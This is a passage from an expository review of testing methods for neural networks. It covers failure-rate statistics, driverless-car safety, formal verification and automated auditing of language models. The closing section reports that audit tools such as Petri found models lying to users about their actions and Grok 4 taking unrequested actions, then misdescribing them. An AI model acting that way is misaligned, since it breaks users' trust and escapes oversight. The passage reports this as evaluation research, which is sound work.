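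*Communications of the ACM* published a short commentary, *A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, with the 2019 *DeepXplore* article. The commentary called DeepXplore's specific metrics and constraints "unlikely to be the final word" and predicted that later researchers would try to improve on them. It also predicted that the core framework would endure. That framework establishes an effective coverage measure based on activations, then uses a constrained search to maximise it.

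The prediction about research was right. Dozens of measures followed, many of them tested against neuron coverage, and Ren and colleagues were still using the framework on language models seven years later. Constrained search has also continued to work well for finding failures. But the framework depends on an effective measure, and it is not clear that any of neuron coverage's successors is one. Surprise coverage worked on simple data with a favourable limit, and boundary coverage rises almost as much for harmless typos as for errors.

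Harel-Canada and colleagues recommend searching for test inputs with several goals at once, including finding failures, keeping the inputs natural-looking and balancing the network's answers. This would keep DeepXplore's idea of searching under constraints, but coverage would no longer be the main goal.

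## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Coverage can't show when few failures remain, so testers need another way to judge whether a system is good enough to use. They usually measure its failure rate, the probability that it fails on an input drawn from the operating distribution, in which each kind of input occurs as often as it does in use. Generators can find thousands of failures, but that number is not an estimate of the failure rate.

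Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

Σ p(x) f(x).

A generator produces x with a different probability, q(x), so the share of its inputs that fail is Σ q(x) f(x). The two sums can differ by any factor. The table compares two hypothetical driving networks, both tested with a generator that puts dense fog in half of its images and light rain in 1%.

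| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| When it fails | Always in dense fog | One time in ten in light rain |
| How common the condition is in use | One image in a million | One image in twenty |
| Failures in 10,000 generated tests | 5,000 | 10 |
| Failure rate in use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |

A tester who compared the two sets of failures would choose network B, which fails 5,000 times as often in use. Similarly, DeepXplore made photograph classifiers disagree on nearly every seed, but this doesn't mean the classifiers get nearly every photograph wrong.

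### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester instead takes n independent inputs from the operating distribution, and the system passes every test. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, this bound is 0.03%. This is the earlier calculation for including a rare condition, solved for p instead of n.

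The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. A system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n would pass all n tests about one time in twenty. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below 3/n need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew about the system beforehand.

If the system fails one test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a tester needs 58% more tests to support the same claim. Three failures raise it to about 7.8/n. If engineers retrain the network to remove a failure, the test count strictly has to start again, as it does for coverage. An oracle that misses half of all failures weakens the bound from a clean run to 6/n.

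### How many miles a driverless car needs

For driverless cars, the bound can be compared with the crash rate of human drivers. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) reports that American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Setting 3/n equal to this rate gives n ≈ 1.6 million, so a driverless car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it does better.

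Waymo, the driverless taxi company, points out that 1.9 is the number of crashes per million miles, while the number of crashed vehicles is 3.3. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own cars, so it should compare them with the higher figure. About 0.9 million miles without a crash would then be enough.

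Deaths are much rarer than crashes. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

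Estimating the rate itself takes longer. The number of rare events in a given distance varies by roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. The table shows the results of Kalra and Paddock's formulas for three kinds of event.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a lower rate | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% |
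|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

At the same speed, the fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe before they go on sale.

A car with half the human death rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Requiring a record with no deaths over that distance protects the public from cars that are no safer than human drivers, but it would also reject many safer cars.

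### Sampling rare conditions on purpose

Most of those miles are uneventful. Importance sampling saves them by producing rare conditions much more often than they occur, then giving each result less weight to correct for this. If a generator draws n inputs x₁ to xₙ with probability q, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The correction works because the generator produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight. The average result is therefore Σ p(x) f(x), the failure rate in use.

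Suppose dense fog occurs in one image in a million, and the generator puts it in one image in a hundred. Each failure in fog then has a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or 1/10,000. In 100,000 tests, about 1,000 images have fog. If the network fails on 200 of them, the estimated contribution of fog to the failure rate is

200 × (1/10,000) / 100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in five million images. With 200 failures, the margin of error is about 14%. A tester using ordinary images would need about a billion of them to see as many failures in fog, so the generator has cut the work by a factor of 10,000.

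This calculation covers only failures in fog. The other 99,000 images have weights of about 1, so if the network passes all of them, the tester knows only that failures in other conditions are rarer than about 3 in 99,000, an upper limit 150 times the rate just calculated for fog. Importance sampling gives precise figures for the conditions the tester oversamples, but leaves estimates for other conditions about as uncertain as before.

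The tester also has to know p, how often fog occurs in use. If fog is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and more tests will not reveal the mistake.

The estimate can also become unreliable when the generator changes many things at once. Suppose there are 50 independent yes-or-no factors, each of which is "yes" 75% of the time in use, while the generator chooses "yes" and "no" equally often. Each "yes" multiplies an image's weight by 1.5 and each "no" by 0.5. Most images get tiny weights, and a few get enormous ones that dominate the result. By a standard approximation, a million such tests give about as much information as 14 ordinary ones. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and say this is why most methods that use it to test driverless cars work only on simple scenarios.

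### Accelerated tests and learned searches

One way around the problem is to alter only the critical moments of a simulated drive, since nearly every second in ordinary traffic carries no information about crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding simulated cars only on these moments. The program learned when another car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and the evaluation corrected for how much more often these manoeuvres occurred than in real traffic.

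They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. That would cut the 51 million miles needed to estimate a human-level crash rate within 20% to between 510 and 51,000. The result is impressive for crashes that other vehicles provoke, but it depends on a realistic model of how people drive, and varying the behaviour of other cars would not reveal how the car under test handles a flooded road.

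Liu and Feng also describe importance splitting, which divides a rare event into stages. A simulated car that comes within ten metres of another may next come within five, then two, and finally hit it. If an event has six stages, and each follows from the previous one a tenth of the time, its probability is one in a million. The tester starts with a few thousand drives instead of a million, makes several copies of each drive that reaches the first stage, lets the copies continue differently, and repeats this at each later stage. The tester then multiplies the six measured fractions to get the estimate. The method suits failures that develop gradually, but it's less useful for an image classifier that either recognises a trailer or doesn't.

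Some learned searches find failures quickly without estimating their rate. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes one that Jonathan Uesato and others built at DeepMind for agents that learn by trial and error. It uses the agent's earlier runs to train a function that predicts which situations are most likely to make the agent fail, then concentrates tests on them. It found in minutes failures that random testing would take days to find or would miss altogether.

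A related experiment at DeepMind tested agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze. On average, the agents did as well as people, but a search found mazes in which they nearly always failed. They kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, even though the mazes then looked very easy. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze. The search revealed a serious weakness, but not how often an agent in use would encounter it. Estimating that would require knowing how common these mazes are in use and weighting the results accordingly.

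For language models, Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the worst results in a smaller test.

### Failure modes the generator never produces

The importance-sampling formula is correct only if q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in use and cause a failure. If the generator never produces inputs that trigger some failure mode, the estimate omits that mode. Suppose the network in the fog example also fails when roadworks close a lane, which adds one failure per 100,000 images, and the generator cannot produce images of roadworks. The true combined failure rate is 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, but the estimate will converge to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 51 times too low.

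The test results don't show that the estimate is wrong. Running ten times as many tests narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate, so the tester becomes more confident in it.

A very small q(x) is nearly as bad as zero. If the generator draws one of these roadworks failures once in 100 million images, each has a weight of 1,000. Out of every 1,000 runs of 100,000 tests each, about 999 will contain none of these failures and give an estimate that is far too low. The other run will contain one and give an estimate about 1,000 times the true rate. The average over all runs is right, but a tester usually has only one run.

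A partial safeguard is to draw half of the tests from the operating distribution and half from the special generator. No weight can then exceed 2, and every condition that occurs in use has some chance of appearing. But with n ordinary tests, conditions much rarer than one in n will probably still be missing. In a simulator, even the ordinary half comes from a model of the road, so it cannot include roadworks that nobody modelled.

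### Estimating how many failure modes remain unseen

A tester can get some information about undiscovered failures from the ones that have appeared only once. If most failure modes have turned up dozens of times, the next test will probably not show a new one. If many have turned up once, there are probably others that have narrowly escaped notice. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate:

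chance that the next test shows a new failure mode ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose each test independently shows failure mode i with probability qᵢ. The chance that n tests all miss it and the next one shows it is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of n tests shows it is n qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first when qᵢ is small. Summing over all modes, the number of modes seen exactly once, divided by n, therefore estimates the expected number of new modes in the next test.

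For example, suppose 10,000 generated tests produce 400 failures, which the tester sorts into 15 failure modes. Six of those modes appeared only once. The chance that the next test shows a sixteenth mode is about 6 in 10,000, so finding it would take roughly 1,700 more tests. This estimate helps the tester decide whether to continue, which the total number of failures alone does not. However, because it is based on six cases, it could easily be off by half.

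The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on how the tester sorts failures into modes. If the tester treats each of the 400 failing images as its own mode, there are 400 modes seen once and the estimate rises from 0.06% to 4%, while putting all 400 into a single group gives an estimate of zero. The formula also assumes independent tests, but a fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones, so one discovery can lead to many similar failures.

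Even a careful estimate holds only for the distribution of inputs that the generator produces. Suppose a tool that changes only brightness finds three failure modes, each hundreds of times. The estimated chance of finding a new mode is zero, and more brightness tests will probably find nothing new. But the network may still fail in rain. If testers know how often each input occurs in use, they can add up importance weights instead of counting modes to correct for conditions that the generator produces too often or too rarely. This does not correct for conditions that the generator never produces.

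### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's taxis provide an observed failure rate from ordinary use. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. With 182 crashes, the rate is known to within about 15%, so chance can't explain the difference. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard.

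Crashes with serious injuries are rare enough for the bound described earlier to be useful. Waymo's cars had about three in 271.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the upper bound for three events, 7.8 crashes over that distance, is about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of deaths alone. That mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a death rate for all American roads.

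These figures come from the company, although it publishes the underlying data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study measured crashes differently, so its percentage needn't match the company's, but it also found a large reduction.

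A failure rate depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet's average depends on where it drives. The cities in Waymo's data get almost no snow. The data also cover only surface streets, because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its cars had problems on freeways in 2026.

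*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the first incidents. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, began updating their software on June 16 and began resuming freeway service on June 25.

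The failures recurred in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and a spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the ban followed corrective actions after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

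The closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the injury-crash rate even if it had included freeways. But a car driving at speed among road workers is still a failure. A low rate of one kind of failure is not evidence that another kind is rare, and a company that tracked only injury crashes would not have detected this problem until someone was hurt.

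The eleven incidents also do not give a failure rate for roadworks, because calculating one would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The incidents are not independent either. Seven cars making the same mistake in one area on one day are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. For the same reason, a million miles without a failure past the same few roadworks would support a much weaker claim than the 3/n bound implies.

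Any list of driving hazards would include roadworks. The cars may have handled a more specific combination badly, a closed lane together with some other hazard, but Waymo's engineers knew about that by June. Listing a condition and repairing the software was still not enough. Other conditions have also been discovered on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before its stop signal had ended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

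By November 30, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that the company had fixed the hand-signal problem but was still working on the closed lanes. For now it keeps the cars off freeways, which prevents them from encountering the closed lanes but does not make them better at handling them.

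## Checking every input in a limited region

Neither a test set nor an estimated failure rate can rule out a failure on an input that nobody tested. A tester can sometimes rule out failures within a limited set of inputs, such as every rotation of one photograph by up to two degrees, or every image whose pixels are all within one brightness level of those in a given image of a 4. If the set is small enough, the tester can run the network on every input in it. Otherwise, the tester can sometimes calculate limits on the network's output that hold for the whole set.

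### One photograph, every rotation

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that rotating an image produces only finitely many different images, even though the angle can take infinitely many values, because pixels have whole-number positions and brightness values. Their tool, VeriVis, moves each pixel along a circle around the centre and rounds the result to the nearest position. A pixel changes position only when its path crosses a line halfway between two positions, so the image stays the same between one crossing and the next. VeriVis calculates the angle of every crossing and runs the network once for each different image.

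Rotating an image of n pixels can move each pixel to at most n positions, so the number of angles to test grows at most with n². Slanting an image has separate horizontal and vertical settings, and the number of combinations to test grows at most with n³. In the review article, Pei and colleagues also give n³ as the limit for rotation, which is correct but looser than necessary.

Even n² is about 2.5 billion for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but checking only a narrow range of angles requires far fewer tests. Checking every rotation of up to two degrees in either direction takes at most 95,496 tests. Running them on the image classifier VGG-19 took about 12 minutes.

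If the network passes, VeriVis has proved that it gives the same answer for every rotation of that photograph within two degrees. The proof assumes this way of rounding, so it doesn't cover the different images produced by software that blends neighbouring pixels or by tilting a real camera. VeriVis also compares each answer with the network's own answer to the original photograph, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog at every angle passes. Combining transformations multiplies the work. Checking all the rotations at each of 200 brightness levels would take about 40 hours per photograph for VGG-19.

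VeriVis works without access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also use it on commercial image-recognition services. But at a tenth of a cent per query, testing all the rotations of one photograph would have cost about $95, and they tried only transformations with fewer variants.

For changes in brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failing images as a gradient search like DeepXplore's. Many of these images are probably at neighbouring brightness levels and fail for the same reason. But the failing levels followed no obvious pattern, so a tester could not have tried a few levels and assumed that the ones in between were safe.

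The review article reports that the tools verified "up to 32%" of the images in ImageNet as robust to the transformations tried. This figure seems to come from Pei and colleagues, who ran VeriVis on 100,000 ImageNet photographs with one classifier, MobileNet. Across four transformations, MobileNet's classification stayed the same for an average of 31.7% of the photographs: 28.5% under one kind of blurring, 34.6% and 31.0% under two filters that replace each pixel with its darkest or brightest neighbour, and 32.8% under reflection.

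Each of these transformations has only three or four variants, so verifying a photograph took only that many tests. The result matters more as evidence of fragility. MobileNet classified 70.7% of the original photographs correctly but gave the same answer to all three reflections of a photograph less than a third of the time.

### Calculating limits instead of running tests

It is impossible to check one by one the 2⁷⁸⁴ or more images that differ from a digit image by at most one brightness level per pixel, or all the values of a continuous input such as the distance to another aircraft. Interval arithmetic handles both cases by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero does the same to each end of its range. Passing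 the input ranges through every layer gives a range that contains every possible output. If the lower end of the range for "4" is above the upper end for every other digit, the network classifies every image in the region as a 4.

The calculated range is often much too wide. The review article uses the example of a network with one input, x, whose two neurons calculate 2x and −x. The output is their sum, 2x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the true output does too. Interval arithmetic instead gives

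[0, 2] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 2],

which is three times as wide. The output could be 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, but the calculation ignores the fact that both receive the same x.

One remedy is to work with formulas for as long as possible before inserting the range of x. Adding 2x and −x symbolically gives x, and inserting the range then gives exactly [0, 1].

Another is to split the region. For x between 0 and ½, plain interval arithmetic gives [−½, 1], and for x between ½ and 1 it gives [0, 1½]. Together they give [−½, 1½], which is narrower than before. With N equal pieces the result is

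[−1/N, 1 + 1/N],

so ten pieces are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.1.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, combined both remedies in a tool called ReluVal. If the calculated range satisfies the property, ReluVal reports a proof. Otherwise it tries a few inputs from the region. It reports any violation as a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. Wang and colleagues proved that splitting can make the range as accurate as one likes, though it may take too long to be useful.

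ReluVal checked a digit-reading network with 1,024 neurons on 5,000 images. For 39.4% of them, it proved that changing each pixel by up to five brightness levels could not change the network's answer. Each proof covers at least 6⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁶¹⁰.

ReluVal has two weaknesses. It suits networks with few inputs, because splitting the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image just once makes 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. It also has to discard the formula relating a neuron's output to the network's inputs when the neuron's sum can be either negative or positive. If the sum lies between −1 and 3, for example, ReluVal records only that the output lies between 0 and 3.

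Neurify, the successor that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe, keeps the connection by placing the output between two straight lines:

¾z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ ¾(z + 1).

Neither line is ever more than ¾ away from the true output, whereas ReluVal's upper limit can be 3 too high. If the final range is still too wide, Neurify splits the problem at a neuron instead of an input, with one case where z is at most zero and another where it is above zero. The neuron follows a linear formula in each case. A standard solver for linear inequalities then looks for a violation. Because the lines are approximate, Neurify checks whether any violation the solver returns is real by running the network on it.

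The table shows what Neurify achieved in 2018 with a limit of one hour per property.

| Task | Inputs | Neurons | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 141 | 37 | 0 |
| Digits | 784 | 48 | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| Digits | 784 | 100 | 271 | 194 | 35 |
| Digits | 784 | 1,024 | 322 | 41 | 137 |
| Digits | 784 | 4,804 | 91 | 476 | 233 |
| Android malware | About 545,000 | 100 | 458 | 21 | 21 |
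| Android malware | About 545,000 | 210 | 437 | 22 | 41 |
| Android malware | About 545,000 | 400 | 297 | 27 | 176 |
| Steering | 30,000 | 10,276 | 80 | 82 | 58 |

The difficulty of enumeration depends mostly on the number of possible inputs, but for a verifier such as Neurify, the size of the network tends to matter more. Neurify decided nearly every question about a malware detector with 545,000 input features and 100 neurons, but left about a third of them undecided when the detector had 400 neurons. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because the regions checked differ.

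The kind of region also matters. On the steering network, Wang and colleagues counted any angle within 30 degrees of the original as safe, a very lenient standard. When every pixel could change separately by one brightness level, Neurify proved safety for five of ten photographs. At two levels it proved safety for only one, and at eight it found violations for all ten. But when all the pixels had to become brighter or darker together, it proved safety for all ten at up to ten levels, because only one number varied.

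Wang and colleagues report that, on average, ReluVal was 200 times as fast as an earlier verifier, Reluplex, and Neurify was 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex. These averages give easy properties as much weight as hard ones. On all fifteen aircraft properties together, Reluplex took at least 420 hours, ReluVal 49 hours and Neurify 5.4 hours, so the total time fell by a factor of about 80 in under two years.

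### Why the worst case is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks with this kind of neuron is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given input violates a property by running the network on it. But a method that always quickly found a violation, or showed that there were none, would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems, including scheduling and logic puzzles. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

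A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Let an input be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The rule "a or b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would allow cheating, so the network also calculates

a − max(0, 2a − 1)

for each input, which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether some input satisfies every rule and keeps all these extra quantities at zero is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

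These formulas need only one layer of neurons between input and output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even for networks this shallow. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), fills a gap in an earlier argument by proving a limit on how long the numbers in a violating input need to be. Without such a limit, writing down the violation might take too long.

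For every known method, there are networks on which the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A verifier that tried both states of every neuron in one of the 300-neuron aircraft networks would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Yet Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of those networks, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Within a given region, many neurons are always active or always inactive, so a verifier doesn't need to try both states for them. A particular trained network may therefore be practical to verify even though the general problem is NP-complete, since it need not resemble a difficult logic puzzle. The NP-completeness result concerns checking a property that someone has already written down, so it has no bearing on the 2019 claim that nobody can completely specify good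 driving.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 groups of tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that thirteen tools took part in 2026. That year's main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. Each task required a tool to prove a property or find a violation, and the time limit averaged about two minutes and twenty seconds per task.

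The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Like Neurify, it bounds neurons with straight lines and splits the cases that remain unclear, but it runs on graphics processors and adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple decided 46%.

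The 94% does not mean that verifiers can answer 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. Research teams propose the tasks, often choosing ones near the limit of what current tools can do, and the competitors vote on which enter the main track. These are some of the networks and properties:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
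| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Answer survives a change of one brightness level per pixel |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Estimated distance is close to the distance requested |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel to the whole image | Answer survives the change |

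A large number of parameters thus does not always prevent such checks, especially when few inputs vary, but memory is a practical limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard methods must fit their calculations into a single graphics processor's memory, and they adapt techniques from training large models to spread the work over several processors.

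Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which usually makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition classifies 83.5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN also proved that changing each colour value by up to two levels out of 255 could not change the correct answer. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network classified 85.4% of the photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found proofs for only 60.3%. The verifier did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the photographs.

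Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than max(0, z). The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and their developers simplified the design to make verification feasible.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a much larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 text samples, it certified that the predicted next word or piece of a word stays the same when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.002. Replacing a word usually changes those numbers far more.

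The method is also weaker than a proof. It multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but sampling showed that some certificates in the experiments were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the errors found, but there may be others.

Ordinary verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. To catch these mistakes, the organisers include logic puzzles with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden violations. They hope to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

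Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so an answer very close to the boundary can differ from the exact result. ReluVal reduces this risk by rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Ladner and colleagues say that the competition's revised rule for checking counterexamples does not fully resolve these borderline cases, because whether a counterexample is valid can still depend on the software that runs the network.

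### Inputs outside the region

Most of these proofs start from a chosen image. Proving that a network reads one photograph correctly under every small change does not prove that it reads other photographs correctly. The aircraft and control-system proofs are different, because a few numbers describe the whole situation and people can state which outputs are unsafe. A region in such a system can cover every state within its limits. Nobody has a formula that picks out every camera image of a pedestrian, so nobody can ask a verifier to prove that the network recognises them all.

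A generative model can sometimes replace the missing formula. One group of competition tasks joins a digit classifier to a model that slants the digits in realistic ways. The verifier must prove that the classifier correctly reads every digit the model can produce from a small region of its latent space. This covers changes that would be awkward to describe pixel by pixel, but not slants the generative model never learned to produce.

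A tester who wants to draw conclusions about unseen photographs has to assume something about where they come from. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs are a random sample of what the network will receive, there is about a 66% chance, give or take one percentage point, that the network will classify a new photograph correctly and that a verifier can prove the answer stable when each colour value changes by up to two levels. The proofs cover only small changes to each test photograph, so the estimate for new photographs relies on ordinary sampling and has the same weakness as any random test set. The proofs don't remove that weakness, because such small colour changes can't create a new condition such as snow on a street.

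## Generated tests for language models

Replacing one word in a prompt usually changes a language model's input by more than a verifier can handle, so engineers mostly rely on tests. They can't test every prompt. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but real prompts are often much longer, and a conversation contains several.

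A prompt that passes a test once can still fail later. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, a single run will miss it 99% of the time, and a hundred runs will all miss it about 37% of the time.

Checking the answers is harder too. Two good replies to the same question may not share a sentence, so a tester can't check a reply just by matching it against a stored one. Some failures take many turns to appear, as when a model corrects a user's false belief at first but gives in after the fifth objection. If the model can act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files, the failure may be an action, so the test needs an environment that responds to the model's actions.

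### How one model tests another

Ethan Perez led two projects in 2022 that used language models to write tests. In one, a model generated prompts that might draw harmful answers from another model, a method called automated red-teaming. In the other, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, models wrote 154 sets of questions about particular behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear. Most questions had a few fixed answers, which made scoring easy but left out behaviour that develops over a conversation.

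Newer tools generate the whole conversation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe one that works as follows.

1. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when it has to choose between several options, and can add example conversations.
2. A language model reads the description and works out how the behaviour might show itself.
3. The model writes scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the instructions for the model under test and the tools it can use.
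4. Another model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, adapting to what the tested model does. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
5. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. It also scores other qualities, such as whether the test was valid, so the researcher can filter out conversations that tested nothing.

Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7, which is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

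Bloom requires the researcher to specify which behaviour to look for, while Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, allows more open-ended exploration. In Petri, an "auditor" model receives a short instruction describing a situation, then plays the users and tools in a long conversation with the tested model. It can go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the tested model's reply. A researcher might use Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

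### What the audits found

Petri found deception and whistleblowing in its first trial, on 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 instructions. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every instruction once on every tested model, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Earlier models much more often helped with requests about drugs or terrorism, or lied to users about what they had done. Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when the user asked about them. A list of single questions would have missed these false descriptions, because they depend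 on earlier actions.

Anthropic makes both the tool and one of the two best models, although the auditors and judges came from several companies. The scores are useful only for comparing models. Anthropic notes that their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

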